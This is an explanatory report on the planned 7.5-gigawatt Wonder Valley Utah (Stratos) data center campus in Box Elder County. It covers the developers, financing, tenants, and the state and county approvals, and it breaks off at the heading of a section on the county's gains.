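# Wonder Valley Utah: the 7.5-gigawatt compute campus planned by O'Leary Digital and West GenCo

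## What the project is and what a reader needs to know first

Wonder Valley Utah is a planned data center campus with its own 7.5-gigawatt power supply. It would stand in Hansel Valley, ranching country north of the Great Salt Lake in Box Elder County, Utah. O'Leary Digital, an infrastructure company chaired by the investor and television personality Kevin O'Leary, is developing it in a joint venture with West GenCo, a Utah company. They plan a "powered compute campus", where tenants take data center buildings together with a dedicated electricity supply. In spring 2026 a state development authority designated about 40,000 acres for the project, and the county commission consented. By early December 2026 the project still lacked a water right and the environmental permits it needs before construction.

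Accounts of the project's progress differ. In July a spokesperson for the state authority told The Salt Lake Tribune (2026) that the agency's work was "paused at this time" because it had nothing to act on. O'Leary replied that his company's work was fully under way. These statements can both be true, because the authority was waiting for permit requests that only the developer can file. In October Paul Palandjian, O'Leary Digital's chief executive, described the stage as "pre-development", with engineering and impact studies in progress, according to KSL's *Box Elder County data center plans quietly edging ahead*. Three lawsuits about the project were pending then.

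The project has two names. O'Leary Digital markets the campus as Wonder Valley Utah, while the state authority calls it the Stratos project, as does most Utah news coverage. Fortune (2026) gives both as names for the same data center. Strictly, the Stratos Project Area is the land and Wonder Valley Utah is the campus on it, but few people make this distinction. *First images of Gensler-designed 60-building data centre development in Utah revealed*, in the design magazine Dezeen, reverses it and describes a "Stratos Hyperscale Data Center" as one part of the Wonder Valley development. "Wonder Valley" alone is also ambiguous, because O'Leary Digital plans another 7.5-gigawatt campus called Wonder Valley in Alberta, Canada.

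### Gigawatts, terawatt-hours and acre-feet

Power is the rate at which energy is produced or used. A gigawatt (GW) is one billion watts of power, or 1,000 megawatts (MW). A plant that delivers one gigawatt through all 8,760 hours of a year produces 8,760 gigawatt-hours of energy, or 8.76 terawatt-hours (TWh). A 7.5 GW plant could therefore produce at most 7.5 × 8.76 = 65.7 TWh a year. Actual output would be lower because no plant runs every engine every hour.

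The units are easy to confuse, even for the press. KSL's *After Stratos controversy, Box Elder County leaders ban big data centers* gives the planned capacity as "7.5 megawatts of energy". The correct figure is 7.5 gigawatts, a thousand times larger, and it measures power rather than energy.

At full output, the 7.5 GW plant would generate nearly twice as much electricity as Utah now uses. The state's average demand is roughly 4 GW, according to the federal figure in Data Center Frontier's *Utah’s Wonder Valley and the Industrialization of AI Infrastructure* (2026). Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts San Diego's average demand at about 800 MW and the largest AI data center then operating, Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle, at about 1,037 MW. Epoch AI counts only the power available to the computing equipment, whereas the Utah figure is generating capacity,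 which also has to cover cooling and any reserve. Even with a generous allowance for those, the campus would be several times larger than any AI data center running today.

The project's planned capacity has also changed. Utah Business (2026), which published the state authority's release, gives it as "up to approximately 7.5 gigawatts" at full buildout. The April development agreement put it at nine gigawatts, according to the radio station KPCW's *MIDA, ‘Shark Tank’ Kevin O’Leary announce new data center project area* (2026). The developer's latest water filing again gives 7.5, according to KSL's *Stratos Project water application reveals new details on massive data center*.

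The developer wants to use around 1,000 acre-feet of water a year. An acre-foot is the amount of water that covers one acre to a depth of one foot, about 326,000 gallons, so the planned use is about 326 million gallons a year. KSL's *Environmental groups file challenge to Stratos data center water-use application* rounds this to 300 million.

### Why AI developers want so much power in one place

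Training an AI model and running it for users both take large numbers of specialized chips, which run on electricity. In training, thousands of chips work on one model and constantly exchange results, which is easier at a single site than across several. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* measures sites in "H100 equivalents", the peak performance of one Nvidia H100 chip. The leading data centers of mid-2024 had about 100,000. Epoch AI estimated 1.4 million for Colossus 2, which it expected to be the most powerful site of 2026. It also calculated that the largest training run could need around 2.5 million within two years if the trend in training continues.

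Better chips offset only part of this growth. Epoch AI found that the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and its September 2026 analysis found that the record for power has doubled every ten months over the same period. The two rates imply that computing per watt doubled about every two years, too slowly to keep power demand from rising. If the ten-month doubling continued, the record would pass 7.5 GW in the spring of 2029. That projection rests on a little over two years of data and may well prove wrong, but it explains why a developer could plan a campus this large in 2026 without sounding absurd to investors.

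The customers for such a site are mostly hyperscalers, companies that run cloud or AI computing at very large scale. The four largest are Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft. Quartz (2026) put their combined capital spending at $413 billion in 2025, up from $224 billion a year earlier, with projections of $600 billion to $700 billion for 2026. O'Leary Digital hopes to rent to hyperscalers, but as of spring 2026 nobody had publicly named one as a tenant.

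### Why some campuses bring their own power plant

A data center normally buys its electricity from a utility. To serve a customer that uses as much power as a city, the utility may first have to build lines and substations and find new supply, and developers do not want to wait. Cleanview's *Bypassing the Grid* puts the time to connect a data center at up to seven years. New power plants are waiting too. S&P Global (2026) counted 1,740 GW of proposed generation and storage waiting to connect to the US grid. Many of those projects will never be built, so the total is a better indicator of congestion than of future supply.

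The campus would generate its own electricity instead of drawing on the public grid, which avoids the queue for a grid connection. The industry calls this "behind the meter" power. Michael Thomas, chief executive of the research firm Cleanview, identified 59 US data centers that plan to do the same. Their announced capacity totals about 90 GW, more than a quarter of all planned data center capacity in the country. Cleanview had earlier counted 46 such data centers, with 56 GW.

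BloombergNEF, an energy research group, found about 114 GW of on-site gas power planned for data centers worldwide but only 2 GW operating, according to Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Plan to Boost On-Site Gas Power 57-Fold, BNEF Says* (2026). A narrower count by S&P Global in early 2026 found six operating data centers with about 1 GW between them. The 7.5 GW planned in Utah would be more than three times the operating total BloombergNEF found. Small plants of this kind already work, but one this large would be unprecedented at a data center.

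The usual fuel is natural gas, because developers can build gas plants faster than nuclear reactors or long transmission lines. Fuel supply therefore influences where campuses go, and Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* gives Texas, which has abundant gas and lighter regulation, as the typical choice. There is also a political reason to generate power on site. In its *Frequently Asked Questions Stratos Project Area*, the Utah Governor's Office told residents that the campus would produce all its own power on site and would not raise their bills. That answer covers only the electricity supply. A plant of several gigawatts still needs gas, water and permission to emit, which affects the state's neighbors and other gas customers even if they have no electrical connection to it.

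### The site

Hansel Valley slopes gently south toward the north arm of the Great Salt Lake. The photojournalist Spenser Heaps (2026), in *Photographer's report*, described green farmland giving way to sagebrush and pasture, then white lakeshore, with a few solitary ranches in between. The project would occupy the valley's southern end. According to the Governor's Office, most of the land is used for seasonal grazing, and much of it is difficult to farm.

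In April, KSL's *Utah, Box Elder County officials mull plan to spur energy production* described a draft map that showed the project area as three separate tracts, a small one beside Interstate 84 at Hansel Valley Road and two larger ones to the south and southwest. The state authority's board papers, MIDA (2026), put the private land at 40,692 acres, nearly 64 square miles. The Salt Lake Tribune's *We toured the land around the Box Elder data center project* (2026) reported springs and a seasonal channel, the Hansel Valley Wash, on the western part of that land, at Bar H Ranch. The data center would take about 10,000 acres. These acreages describe the spring plan. In June the developers agreed to cut the footprint sharply, Sandor (2026) reported in *O'Leary agrees to dramatically reduce Stratos Project data center footprint*.

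The Governor's Office says the closest data center building would be about 10 miles from the Great Salt Lake, and that Salt Lake City is closer to the lake than that. Springs in the area feed the lake, which is shrinking, so the distance matters less than it seems. At Monument Point, where the water reached the rocks in 1869, Heaps found dry lakebed stretching into the distance.

The project came here mainly because the Ruby Pipeline, a 680-mile interstate natural gas line, crosses northern Utah close to the site. Paul Morris, who directs the state authority, told county commissioners that the pipeline was one reason for the choice, along with fiber-optic networks and an educated workforce (Knox and Cabrera, 2026, *5 things to know about MIDA*).

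The project area also includes 1,279 acres of military and state-owned desert land at the Utah Test and Training Range. This land is at least 30 miles south of the campus, according to the survey coordinates in the plan. It is included more because of the authority's military mission than because of the data center's layout.

### Who decides, and what has happened so far

O'Leary Digital leads the development and is responsible for finding money and tenants. West GenCo handles permitting and coordination with state regulators, according to O'Leary Digital (2026). Energy Central described West GenCo as a real estate and investment company in Alpine, Utah, with no active projects on its website. The Military Installation Development Authority (MIDA), a state body, sets land-use rules inside its project areas. The Utah Legislature created it in 2007 to promote development tied to the military.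 The Box Elder County Commission, the county's three-member elected government, had to consent before MIDA could include private land in a project area. The State Engineer, Teresa Wilhelmsen, heads Utah's Division of Water Rights and decides change applications, which are requests to use an existing water right for a new purpose, place or season.

The main dates, all in 2026:

- February 17: O'Leary Digital announces the joint venture in O'Leary Digital's *O’Leary Digital Forms Joint Venture to Advance 7.5 GW Wonder Valley Utah* (2026).
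- March 25: The Division of Water Rights receives a first change application. County commissioners learn of the project from MIDA the same day, by their account to the public as FOX 13 News relayed it.
- April 24: MIDA's board approves the Stratos Project Area.
- May 4: The county commission gives its consent, in a unanimous vote that News From The States reported.
- May 6: The applicant, Bar H Ranch, withdraws the water filing, as a state letter confirms in Utah Division of Water Rights' *Change Application Withdrawal* (2026).
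- May 8: Opponents file for a referendum on the county's decision.
- June 4: O'Leary accepts conditions from the president of the Utah Senate, according to Daily Herald's *Changing the plan* (2026).
- October 15: An O'Leary Digital subsidiary files a new change application.
- December 1: The period for formal protests against that application closes.
- December 2: The county commission bans large data centers in unincorporated areas but leaves Stratos free to proceed.

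## The joint venture of February 2026: partners, money and tenants

O'Leary Digital announced the joint venture in a short press release from Miami on February 17, 2026. The release is promotional, but it was the first public account of the partners, the land and the money. Later records confirm or complicate several of its claims.

O'Leary Digital published two versions of its announcement. The first, dated February 17, places the campus in "the Golden Spike District of Box Elder County". The second, issued on February 18 through the British site of the distributor PR Newswire, places it only in Utah and omits a list of five company leaders. Both make the same claims about power, land and money. O'Leary Digital did not explain the differences, which may only reflect editing for readers abroad. TechRepublic's *Shark Tank's Kevin O'Leary Plots Massive Data Centers Across US, Canada* (2026)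 repeated the county's name on March 5. County commissioners nevertheless say they learned of the project on March 25, 36 days after the company had publicly named their county.

### O'Leary Digital and its backers

Paul Palandjian, O'Leary Digital's chief executive, is also a co-founder, according to KSL's *Developers of mega data center promise environmental considerations, community benefit*. O'Leary has argued for the campus on national television, while Palandjian has helped explain it in Utah. Before the county vote, he told KSL that the project would initially create 2,000 jobs and that he believed the more aggressive opposition came from groups outside the state.

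The leadership list in the February 17 version adds three names. Carl Agren is chief operating officer, and Ashley Davis is a partner who oversees federal and state government matters. Brian Inskeep of InPwr Inc. is listed as "Lead Investor and Board Member". InPwr is also the project's electrical infrastructure contractor. Such arrangements are not unusual in construction, but InPwr could profit from building the campus even if the finished campus earned its owners little. O'Leary Digital probably has more than one owner, since it has a lead investor, although O'Leary is usually described as owning it.

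O'Leary has some background in the business. TechRepublic points to his investment in Bitzero, which Byron's *Table for 1%, Your Permit Is Ready* describes as a bitcoin mining company with operations in Finland, Norway and North Dakota. Bitcoin mines, like data centers, depend on cheap power for halls full of computers, though none comes near 7.5 GW. The release lists no campus that O'Leary Digital has completed. In December 2025 O'Leary's representative told the Utah governor's office that O'Leary "has a data center facility in Alberta", according to emails in The Salt Lake Tribune's *How early did Utah's governor know about the Box Elder data center* (2026). Two months later, by the company's account, the Alberta campus was still in permitting.

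Data Center Frontier reported that the developer in the agreement with the state authority is a separate company, O'Leary Digital Utah Development Company. Developers often create a company for each project. Lenders can then take security over that project's land, contracts and income, and the parent company is not normally liable for the project company's debts.

### West GenCo

In the release, O'Leary Digital assigned West GenCo only permitting and coordination with the state, a narrow role for half of a joint venture. Later descriptions of the company differ. Deseret News (2026), relying on the trade site Data Center Dynamics, called it a newly formed energy developer, while Energy Central described a real estate and investment company in Alpine. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Shark Tank's Kevin O'Leary wants to build a massive $100 billion data…*, wrote that the project "is being developed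 through West GenCo", which makes it sound like the main vehicle. The state authority's release, in Utah Business, describes a partnership that "includes" both companies, so it may have other members.

Neither these accounts nor the February release names anyone who owns or manages West GenCo. The next place to look is Utah's business registry, where a limited liability company must name a registered agent but not necessarily its owners. Until someone identifies an owner, the public cannot tell whether West GenCo contributed land, money or only local knowledge, or whether anyone behind the company has ties to the officials who approved the project. No evidence of such ties has emerged.

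O'Leary and his representatives did much of the visible work with Utah's government. Alexander Tarbet, a government strategist representing O'Leary, wrote to Governor Spencer Cox's office on December 16, 2025 to ask for a meeting. O'Leary met Cox on January 8, almost six weeks before the joint venture became public. Tarbet also sought a meeting that day with Utah House Speaker Mike Schultz, whose assistant declined because of a scheduling conflict. The Tribune's account of these emails does not mention West GenCo. O'Leary Ventures, another of O'Leary's companies, later hired the lobbyists Casey Hill and Lincoln Shurtz, according to public records that FOX 13 News reviewed.

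Lobbying and permitting are different jobs, so these facts do not contradict the release. A permitting specialist may spend months on engineering studies and draft applications before submitting anything to a regulator. But the state authority was still waiting for permit requests in July, five months after the announcement.

O'Leary told the authority's board on April 24 that he had "heard about this opportunity just five months ago", which would be late November 2025. He did not say who told him. A local partner such as West GenCo could have brought him the site, but nobody has said publicly that it did.

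### Claims about power, land and contractors

O'Leary Digital calls the combined capacity of the Utah and Alberta power plants a "15-gigawatt initial power plan". Both campuses would grow in phases, depending on tenant demand, so 7.5 GW is the planned final capacity, not a commitment.

The release is also vague about where Utah's power would come from, referring only to "access to major interstate natural gas infrastructure". TechRepublic noted in March that neither partner had explained how they would secure 7.5 GW. In April, the state authority's director, Paul Morris, told county commissioners that all the power would come from gas off the Ruby Pipeline.

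O'Leary Digital counted about 26,000 acres "under development" in Alberta and Utah together, but it is unclear how much of that was in Utah. Byron, who writes a personal newsletter, recounts a January interview with the cryptocurrency outlet CoinDesk in which O'Leary split the same total into 13,000 acres in Alberta and 13,000 in locations he would not disclose. If the undisclosed half was all in Utah, the Utah site roughly tripled by April, when the state authority approved about 40,000 private acres. "Under development" also did not mean that the developers owned the land. About a dozen private owners in Utah and Idaho, some of them big ranchers, were offering their land for the deal, according to the subheading of The Salt Lake Tribune's *Unraveling the patchwork of landownership behind Utah's massive data center project* (2026).

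O'Leary Digital named seven firms as its "execution team":

- Gensler, for architecture and master planning
- KPMG, for financial and tax advice
- InPwr, for electrical infrastructure
- CenCore Group, for security
- Kent Data Centers, formerly Sudlows, for data center design and engineering
- Clayco, as construction manager and general contractor in Utah
- PCL Construction, as construction manager in Alberta

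These are mostly advisers and designers, whom a developer needs before it can apply for permits. The release names Clayco as general contractor but gives no contract values, and being named does not mean that Clayco has an order to build. The clearest evidence of work done is Gensler's design, published by Dezeen, for clusters of pale buildings with deep, glazed entrances. Palandjian told the magazine that he wanted to avoid the industry's usual "eyesores". O'Leary Digital does not yet know its customer, so it makes sense to keep the plans flexible. It promised only "representative" designs for the interiors, which a tenant could adapt by changing the power density or the cooling, and said that each campus could serve one tenant or several.

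In the release, O'Leary Digital says it believes, based on public information, that the two campuses form "the largest integrated powered compute infrastructure development currently underway globally". The claim combines sites in two countries and counts permitting as being under way. The Utah campus alone is smaller than at least two other planned projects. In August 2026 OpenAI announced a data center in Ohio for which its partners envision 9.2 GW of new gas-fired power, according to Axios' *OpenAI announces massive data center in Ohio with Nvidia guarantee* (2026). Another Utah campus, near Delta, is planned to reach as much as 10 GW, according to New Project Media's *Developer taps Moelis for capital raise*.

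### "Capitalized", and what the release leaves out

O'Leary Digital said it had "capitalized" both campuses to take them "through permitting and toward shovel-ready execution", meaning it had money for studies, designs, lawyers and applications. It did not give the amount or claim to have money for construction. In a Facebook post the same month, quoted in The Salt Lake Tribune's *'Hyperscale' data center project in Utah* (2026), O'Leary wrote that the company needed every incentive Utah could offer "because we have to raise billions to build this power", with the data centers to follow.

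The company also said it had retained "a blue-chip roster of leading global investment banks" to arrange equity and debt for each project, but it named none of them. Banks in this role look for investors and help design the deal, usually without promising to lend. Other developers have been more specific. The developer of the Delta campus, for example, hired the investment bank Moelis to raise capital, New Project Media reported.

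Neither version gives the partners' ownership shares, the project's cost, a tenant or a schedule, and neither mentions water. Developers often keep commercial terms private at this stage, so the omissions are not suspicious in themselves, but they make the announcement hard to evaluate. Outsiders cannot tell who controls the venture, who would bear a loss or whether the project is late.

### How developers finance a campus

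Developers usually finance a campus like this in stages, with the cheapest money coming last. They first secure land, often by paying a fee for an option, which is the right to buy at an agreed price before a certain date. This lets them decide against buying if a permit fails. The terms of the Hansel Valley land deals are not public. Morris told county commissioners that "the water that they're buying is part of getting the land", which suggests that O'Leary Digital intends to buy the land rather than lease it.

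Permits, engineering and local agreements come next. The developer and its early investors pay for this work from their own funds, because a lender has nothing yet to take as security. They lose most of that money if the project fails, so costs that are small next to a multibillion-dollar plant can matter a good deal at this stage. Box Elder County said it would need $16.2 million to cover project-related expenses, "several million dollars" more than the developer had anticipated, according to The Salt Lake Tribune's *Box Elder County wanted data center project money up front* (2026). The state authority objected on O'Leary's behalf.

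A signed lease is the turning point in financing a campus, because a hyperscaler's commitment to pay rent for many years gives lenders an income they can lend against. An empty campus offers them only land and the prospect of future rent. Contracts to buy power help in the same way. In a Milken Institute (2026) transcript of a panel in May, a speaker comparing the United States with growth markets abroad said that long-term contracts "are what unlocks that financing". Data Center Frontier's *Land & Expand* (2026), published on December 2, likewise attributes the latest round of agreements to access to power, customer commitments and increasingly sophisticated financing.

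Once a tenant has signed, the developer raises the construction money. Some of it is equity, from investors who own part of the project and take the first losses, and the rest is debt, which the developer repays from the rent. Related Digital, which is building a $16 billion campus for the software company Oracle in Saline Township, Michigan, closed such a deal in April (Related Digital, 2026). Related Digital and funds affiliated with the investment firm Blackstone supplied the equity. Funds and accounts managed by PIMCO, a large bond investor, anchored the long-term, fixed-rate debt. The campus was "purpose-built for Oracle", so the lenders knew from the beginning whose rent would repay them.

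Even then, financing may be hard to get. In December 2025 the Financial Times reported that the Michigan project was "in limbo" because funding talks with the investment firm Blue Owl had stalled over debt terms and possible delays. One of the companies involved denied this, according to Michigan Public's *Developers dispute that financing for Michigan data center project is "in limbo"* (2025). The financing closed four months later, with Blackstone as the outside equity investor.

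Lenders also charge more when they doubt the tenant. Bisnow's *Related, Oracle Finalizing $16B Data Center Financing Deal* reported that analysts at the bank TD Cowen wrote in January that projects relying on Oracle were having trouble raising money, and that some paid as much as 4.5 percentage points above the standard rates for such projects. On $10 billion of debt, that would add $450 million a year. If a tenant as large as Oracle can push up the rate that far, a campus with no tenant would probably struggle to borrow except on very expensive terms.

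A third party can make up for a tenant's weaker credit by guaranteeing its payments. The chipmaker Nvidia has provided a guarantee for OpenAI's Ohio project. Nvidia also announced a $1.5 billion investment in SB Energy, a developer of the site, which drew criticism that AI companies are funding their own customers. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, rejected the criticism, saying "OpenAI will pay the lease." O'Leary Digital has announced neither a tenant nor a guarantor.

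Leaving equipment orders until the end of this sequence is risky. Engines, turbines, transformers and cooling systems can take years to arrive, so a developer that waits for its construction loan may lose its place in the manufacturer's queue, but ordering early means putting down deposits before any tenant has signed. The problem is worse for a campus with its own power plant, because the tenant wants proof that the power will arrive on time, the lender wants the tenant's signature, and the manufacturer wants its deposit. At this stage, the developer's own investors usually take the first risk.

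O'Leary's public remarks suggest that he accepts this. His Facebook post put the power plant first and the data centers afterwards. On June 10 he told Nate Carlisle of FOX 13 that tenants would come once there was something built for them, and that his company was in negotiation (Carlisle, 2026, *In new interview, O'Leary talks that poll*). This is a reasonable sales pitch because hyperscalers lack power, but investors would have to pay for a very large gas plant before anyone has agreed to use it. The project could reduce this risk by building in small steps, or by selling power to the grid if no tenant came, but a grid connection would bring back some of the delay that on-site generation is meant to avoid.

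### What it might cost

O'Leary and the press have given very different totals for the project. In May, Quiroz-Gutierrez called the campus a $100 billion project in Fortune without explaining the figure. O'Leary told FOX 13 News of "$15 billion worth of investment". The two figures may cover different things, such as the whole campus and an opening stage, but O'Leary Digital has not published a budget showing what each includes.

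Huang's estimate of the cost per gigawatt gives a rough check. He told analysts in August 2025 that an AI data center costs about $50 billion to $60 billion per gigawatt, including about $35 billion for Nvidia's products. That leaves $15 billion to $25 billion for the buildings, cooling, electrical systems and everything else. Huang has a reason to talk up the size of the market because he sells the chips, but he also knows what they cost.

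| Capacity | Without Nvidia's products | With Nvidia's products |
|---|---|---|
| 1 GW | $15–25 billion | $50–60 billion |
| 3 GW (the first phase as described in April) | $45–75 billion | $150–180 billion |
| 7.5 GW (the full campus) | $113–188 billion | $375–450 billion |

The table probably overstates the cost of the computing, because it treats every gigawatt of generating capacity as a gigawatt of data center. If a third of the 7.5 GW were held in reserve, 5 GW would remain for data centers, and the total with chips would fall to between $250 billion and $300 billion. However, Huang's estimate may not include the cost of an on-site gas plant.

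Actual deals suggest a lower cost for everything except the chips. A partnership that includes Blue Owl and the developer Crusoe raised $11.6 billion for the second phase of a 1.2 GW campus in Abilene, Texas, according to Bisnow's *New Data Center Firm Led By Industry Vets Helps Secure $11.6B Financing*. Dividing that sum by the capacity of the whole campus gives $9.7 billion per gigawatt, but the true figure for the second phase must be higher because the money covered only part of the campus. Fortune's $100 billion for the nine gigawatts in its article is about $11 billion per gigawatt, and its $70 billion for the Alberta campus is about $9 billion per gigawatt.

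$100 billion is a plausible order of magnitude for buildings and power, though on the low side, but it is far too little to fill the campus with chips as well. At Fortune's implied rate, O'Leary's $15 billion would pay for about 1.4 GW, less than half of the first phase.

In a typical lease, the developer provides the building and power, and the tenant buys the chips and replaces them as they age. Morris assumed a similar split when he defended tax relief on equipment, arguing that no hyperscaler would come if it had to pay personal property tax on chips that lose their value quickly. By Huang's figures, O'Leary Digital would have to raise $45 billion to $75 billion for a first phase of 3 GW, while its tenants would spend around $105 billion on Nvidia's products. The tenants' spending would equal 15 to 18 percent of the four largest hyperscalers' combined capital spending for 2026, which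 Quartz reported was projected at $600 billion to $700 billion. Those four could spread the purchases over several years, but few other companies could consider spending that much.

### The search for tenants

Morris told the state authority's board on April 24 that "there's only five hyperscalers in America," so it was easy to guess whom the developer was negotiating with. He named none of them, but the Tribune listed Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Meta and Apple. At the same meeting O'Leary said that "we've got the tenants knocking on our door", though the board was being asked to cut taxes so that his company could "lure the hyperscalers" to Utah. Both may have been true, since a company can show interest in several sites and take the best offer, and O'Leary acknowledged that other campuses were competing.

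O'Leary has also raised the possibility of government customers. WNYC's *The small Utah county fighting a massive data center* replays a late-April Fox News interview in which he mentioned the hyperscalers and then the Pentagon, and said the site would be very secure. Military use would suit the state authority's mission, and the February release had advertised the site's closeness to the aerospace and defense industries. No federal agency has publicly committed to take space there.

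In spring 2026, Data Center Frontier wrote that the lack of a tenant was not unusual, because developers frequently secure land, approvals and power before they announce a customer. It still considered the absence significant for a first phase of 3 GW. It argued that any large customer would want confidence that the developer could deliver power on schedule, get permits, obtain electrical and cooling equipment, find a sustainable water supply, meet carbon requirements and connect to enough fiber. A hyperscaler that signed now, with the water right and the environmental permits still undecided, would either accept the risk that they might not be granted or insist on a right to withdraw if either was refused.

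In July, Luke Barnes wrote in The New Republic article *This Data Center Is Everything That Everyone Hates About AI* that the project had "yet to have a tenant". No tenant appears to have been announced by early December, six months after O'Leary told FOX 13 that his company was negotiating.

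## How the state authority and the county approved the project area

O'Leary Digital had no tenant to announce in spring 2026, but it obtained land-use rules and tax terms for the campus within ten days. On April 24, MIDA's board approved five measures on the Stratos Project Area in about an hour. The Box Elder County Commission consented on May 4, which put the plan into effect. The votes determined who regulates the land and who receives the tax revenue, but left air and water permits to other state agencies.

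### MIDA's powers and earlier projects

The Utah Legislature created MIDA a few years after Hill Air Force Base survived a national round of base closures. Lawmakers wanted private companies to develop underused military land to bring jobs and tax revenue to the bases and nearby communities. Within its project areas, MIDA can issue bonds, levy taxes and regulate land use. State Senator Jerry Stevenson, vice chair of MIDA's board, told fellow lawmakers in 2024 that MIDA has all the powers of a city, according to Knox and Cabrera.

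The governor appoints five of the seven voting members of MIDA's board, and the Senate president and House speaker appoint one each. Senate President Stuart Adams chairs the board. Adams and Stevenson have faced scrutiny for accepting campaign donations from developers of MIDA projects, and both have said the donations do not affect their decisions. Knox and Cabrera do not name any donor connected with Stratos.

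Inside a project area, MIDA's rules replace the county's, including its ordinances on land use, health and business licenses, according to the development agreement in MIDA's board papers. Private land can join a project area only if the county consents by resolution and each landowner also consents. This is the county's only chance to refuse, and afterwards it can only hold MIDA to the terms it negotiated.

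MIDA had six project areas before Stratos. In one, the Falcon Hill Aerospace Research Park, aerospace and defense companies operate on about 525 acres partly inside Hill Air Force Base, KSL reported. Another, the ski development Deer Valley East Village, has a less obvious military purpose. MIDA had wanted to build a hotel on land that Park City then preserved as open space, so it moved its plans to neighboring Wasatch County. The Grand Hyatt there offers 100 of its 381 rooms at special rates to active and retired service members. The county's manager, Justin Grabau, told Knox and Cabrera that the project had brought tax revenue and jobs, and described "a very collaborative relationship" with MIDA.

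Wasatch County also signed an interlocal agreement with MIDA, but its experience offers Box Elder County only limited reassurance because MIDA's project there occupies just 14.5 acres. KPCW reported that Paul Morris, MIDA's executive director, told the board that Stratos would be more than ten times as large as MIDA's two largest projects combined.

### Five votes on April 24

The state's economic development office referred the project to MIDA in January, having recognized a military use for a large data center, as Morris later told county commissioners. The board took it up three months later. O'Leary, a Hill Air Force Base official and a National Guard general spoke in favor. Draft minutes from MIDA (2026) mention no opposing speaker and record a unanimous vote on each measure:

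- The area plan designated the land and stated the project's purposes.
- The development standards became the land-use code for the private land.
- The development agreement fixed the developer's rights and its share of property tax payments.
- The energy tax ordinance imposed a tax of 0.5 percent on energy.
- The interlocal agreement covered county services, limits on development and payments to the county.

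The minutes record that Karl McMillan seconded the motion to adopt the area plan, but the board papers for the same meeting include thanks for his service and list his seat as vacant after his resignation. His vote did not affect the outcome, since the other six voting members agreed.

The board was also voting on unfinished documents. The draft interlocal agreement left the name of the construction access road blank, and its clause on amendments broke off after "(i)". The resolution on the development agreement named Wasatch County in a passage about Box Elder County, probably because staff had reused text from Deer Valley. The area plan gave April 26 as the date of the county's consent, two days after the board's meeting and eight days before the county commission voted.

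MIDA's board approved the contracts in near-final form and let staff correct them, as boards often do with long contracts. Some of the remaining conflicts were substantial. The development standards provided for housing in a mixed-use zone, while the interlocal agreement banned all housing except temporary quarters for construction workers. The board left Morris to make the standards match the agreements. The terms below come from the texts before the board, and the signed versions may differ in places.

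### How the proposal reached the county

The commissioners had known about the project for a month by then. MIDA briefed them on March 25, and the next day two of the three, Lee Perry and Boyd Bingham, met landowners and project representatives at a family property in Hansel Valley. Neither meeting had public notice, according to FOX 13 News' *County commissioners had two meetings about Stratos data center*. Joel Campbell, a retired journalism professor who helped legislators write Utah's open meetings law, told the station that the county should have given notice. A county spokeswoman replied that the meetings were informational and that the commissioners made no decisions.

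Campbell probably has the better argument, because the law does not require a vote for a gathering to count as a meeting. But he saw no remedy, since there was no vote to undo and the law sets no penalty. According to the spokeswoman, the commissioners told MIDA they were disappointed that state officials and landowners had been discussing the project for months without them.

At a county meeting on April 22, the rancher LuAnn Adams said people had told her "Shh, don't tell anybody" about the plans. Tim Munns, who has land in the project area, had decided to support the project because he thought it was too late to stop it, according to KPCW.

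MIDA had hoped for a decision within days, and its area plan would take effect at 7 p.m. on April 24 if the county had consented by then. A notice from Box Elder County (2026) scheduled a special commission meeting for 5 p.m. that day, but the county canceled it. The commissioners met on April 27 instead and postponed their decision for a week after a public backlash, The Salt Lake Tribune (2026) reported. They also said they had hired a Salt Lake City law firm, Smith Hartvigsen, after receiving details of the proposal at the "last hour", according to FOX 13 News. Much of the firm's work was drafting and revising the interlocal agreement.

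### The county's vote on May 4

The commission met at the county fairgrounds in Tremonton at 4 p.m. on a Monday. The agenda that Box Elder County (2026) posted a week earlier listed a discussion by the commissioners, a resolution approving the interlocal agreement and another consenting to the project area, but no public comment.

Estimates of the crowd range from more than 600 (KVNU, *Box Elder officials override protests to okay proposed data center*) to about 1,100 (Cabrera, 2026, *Hundreds cry out as Box Elder commissioners wave in massive data center*). Most people there opposed the project, and many shouted over the commissioners. Tyler Vincent, the commission's chair, pleaded for calm, and Bingham told the crowd, "For hell's sake, grow up."

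After about half an hour, the commissioners moved to a small side room closed to the public, and a screen in the hall showed the rest of the meeting, according to KSL's *Box Elder County commissioners OK controversial data center proposal*. They approved both resolutions unanimously. The commissioners left the hall because of the shouting, but the agenda included no public comment, so the audience would have had no scheduled chance to speak even if it had been quiet. Opponents have since challenged the votes in court.

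The commissioners gave different reasons for voting yes. Vincent said that nobody on the commission would benefit financially. Perry said the interlocal agreement provided "guardrails", according to KIVI's *Utah's Box Elder County Commission votes to allow controversial data center*. Bingham argued that if the commission refused, the project "could still move forward using different means", and he expected other agencies to deal with many of the concerns, according to Utah Public Radio's *Box Elder County approved the largest data center in the country* (2026). The commissioners estimated the project's cost at more than $1 billion, according to the same report, while the lower of O'Leary's public figures is $15 billion.

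Bingham's argument has some merit. The land had no county zoning, so officials believed they would have little leverage without an agreement, according to Utah Citizens' Counsel's *Power, Water, and Preemption*. A developer might have built there without MIDA, but it would have lost the tax terms that only MIDA could offer, which O'Leary and Morris both considered important for attracting hyperscalers. The commission could also have tried to write its own rules, as it did in December when it banned large data centers elsewhere in the unincorporated county. Refusing consent probably would not have guaranteed that the valley stayed undeveloped, but it would have made the campus harder to finance.

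### What the developer gained

The development agreement gives O'Leary Digital Utah Development Company "vested rights" for 30 years, so the company can generally build under the rules in force on April 24, 2026, even if MIDA later adopts stricter ones. There are exceptions for safety codes, changes in federal law and compelling public interests. A MIDA moratorium on development would not apply to the project unless the board found it necessary to protect a compelling public interest. The agreement takes effect only after the company or an affiliate acquires the land.

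In return, the company must complete at least 3 GW of generating capacity within five years, by April 2031. It then gets exclusive rights to develop power plants, data centers and advanced manufacturing across the private land. Another company needs O'Leary Digital's consent to build any of these there, and O'Leary Digital may not unreasonably withhold consent if it is not developing such projects itself.

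The agreement is less clear about what would happen if the developer missed the deadline. Its opening section makes the whole contract depend on the minimum capacity being built. But the section on defaults bars both sides from ending the contract or claiming damages, and allows them only to ask a court to enforce it. MIDA could argue that the contract had lapsed, and the developer could argue that MIDA had no right to end it. New environmental regulations could excuse a delay, but a change in the developer's finances could not.

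### What the county gained

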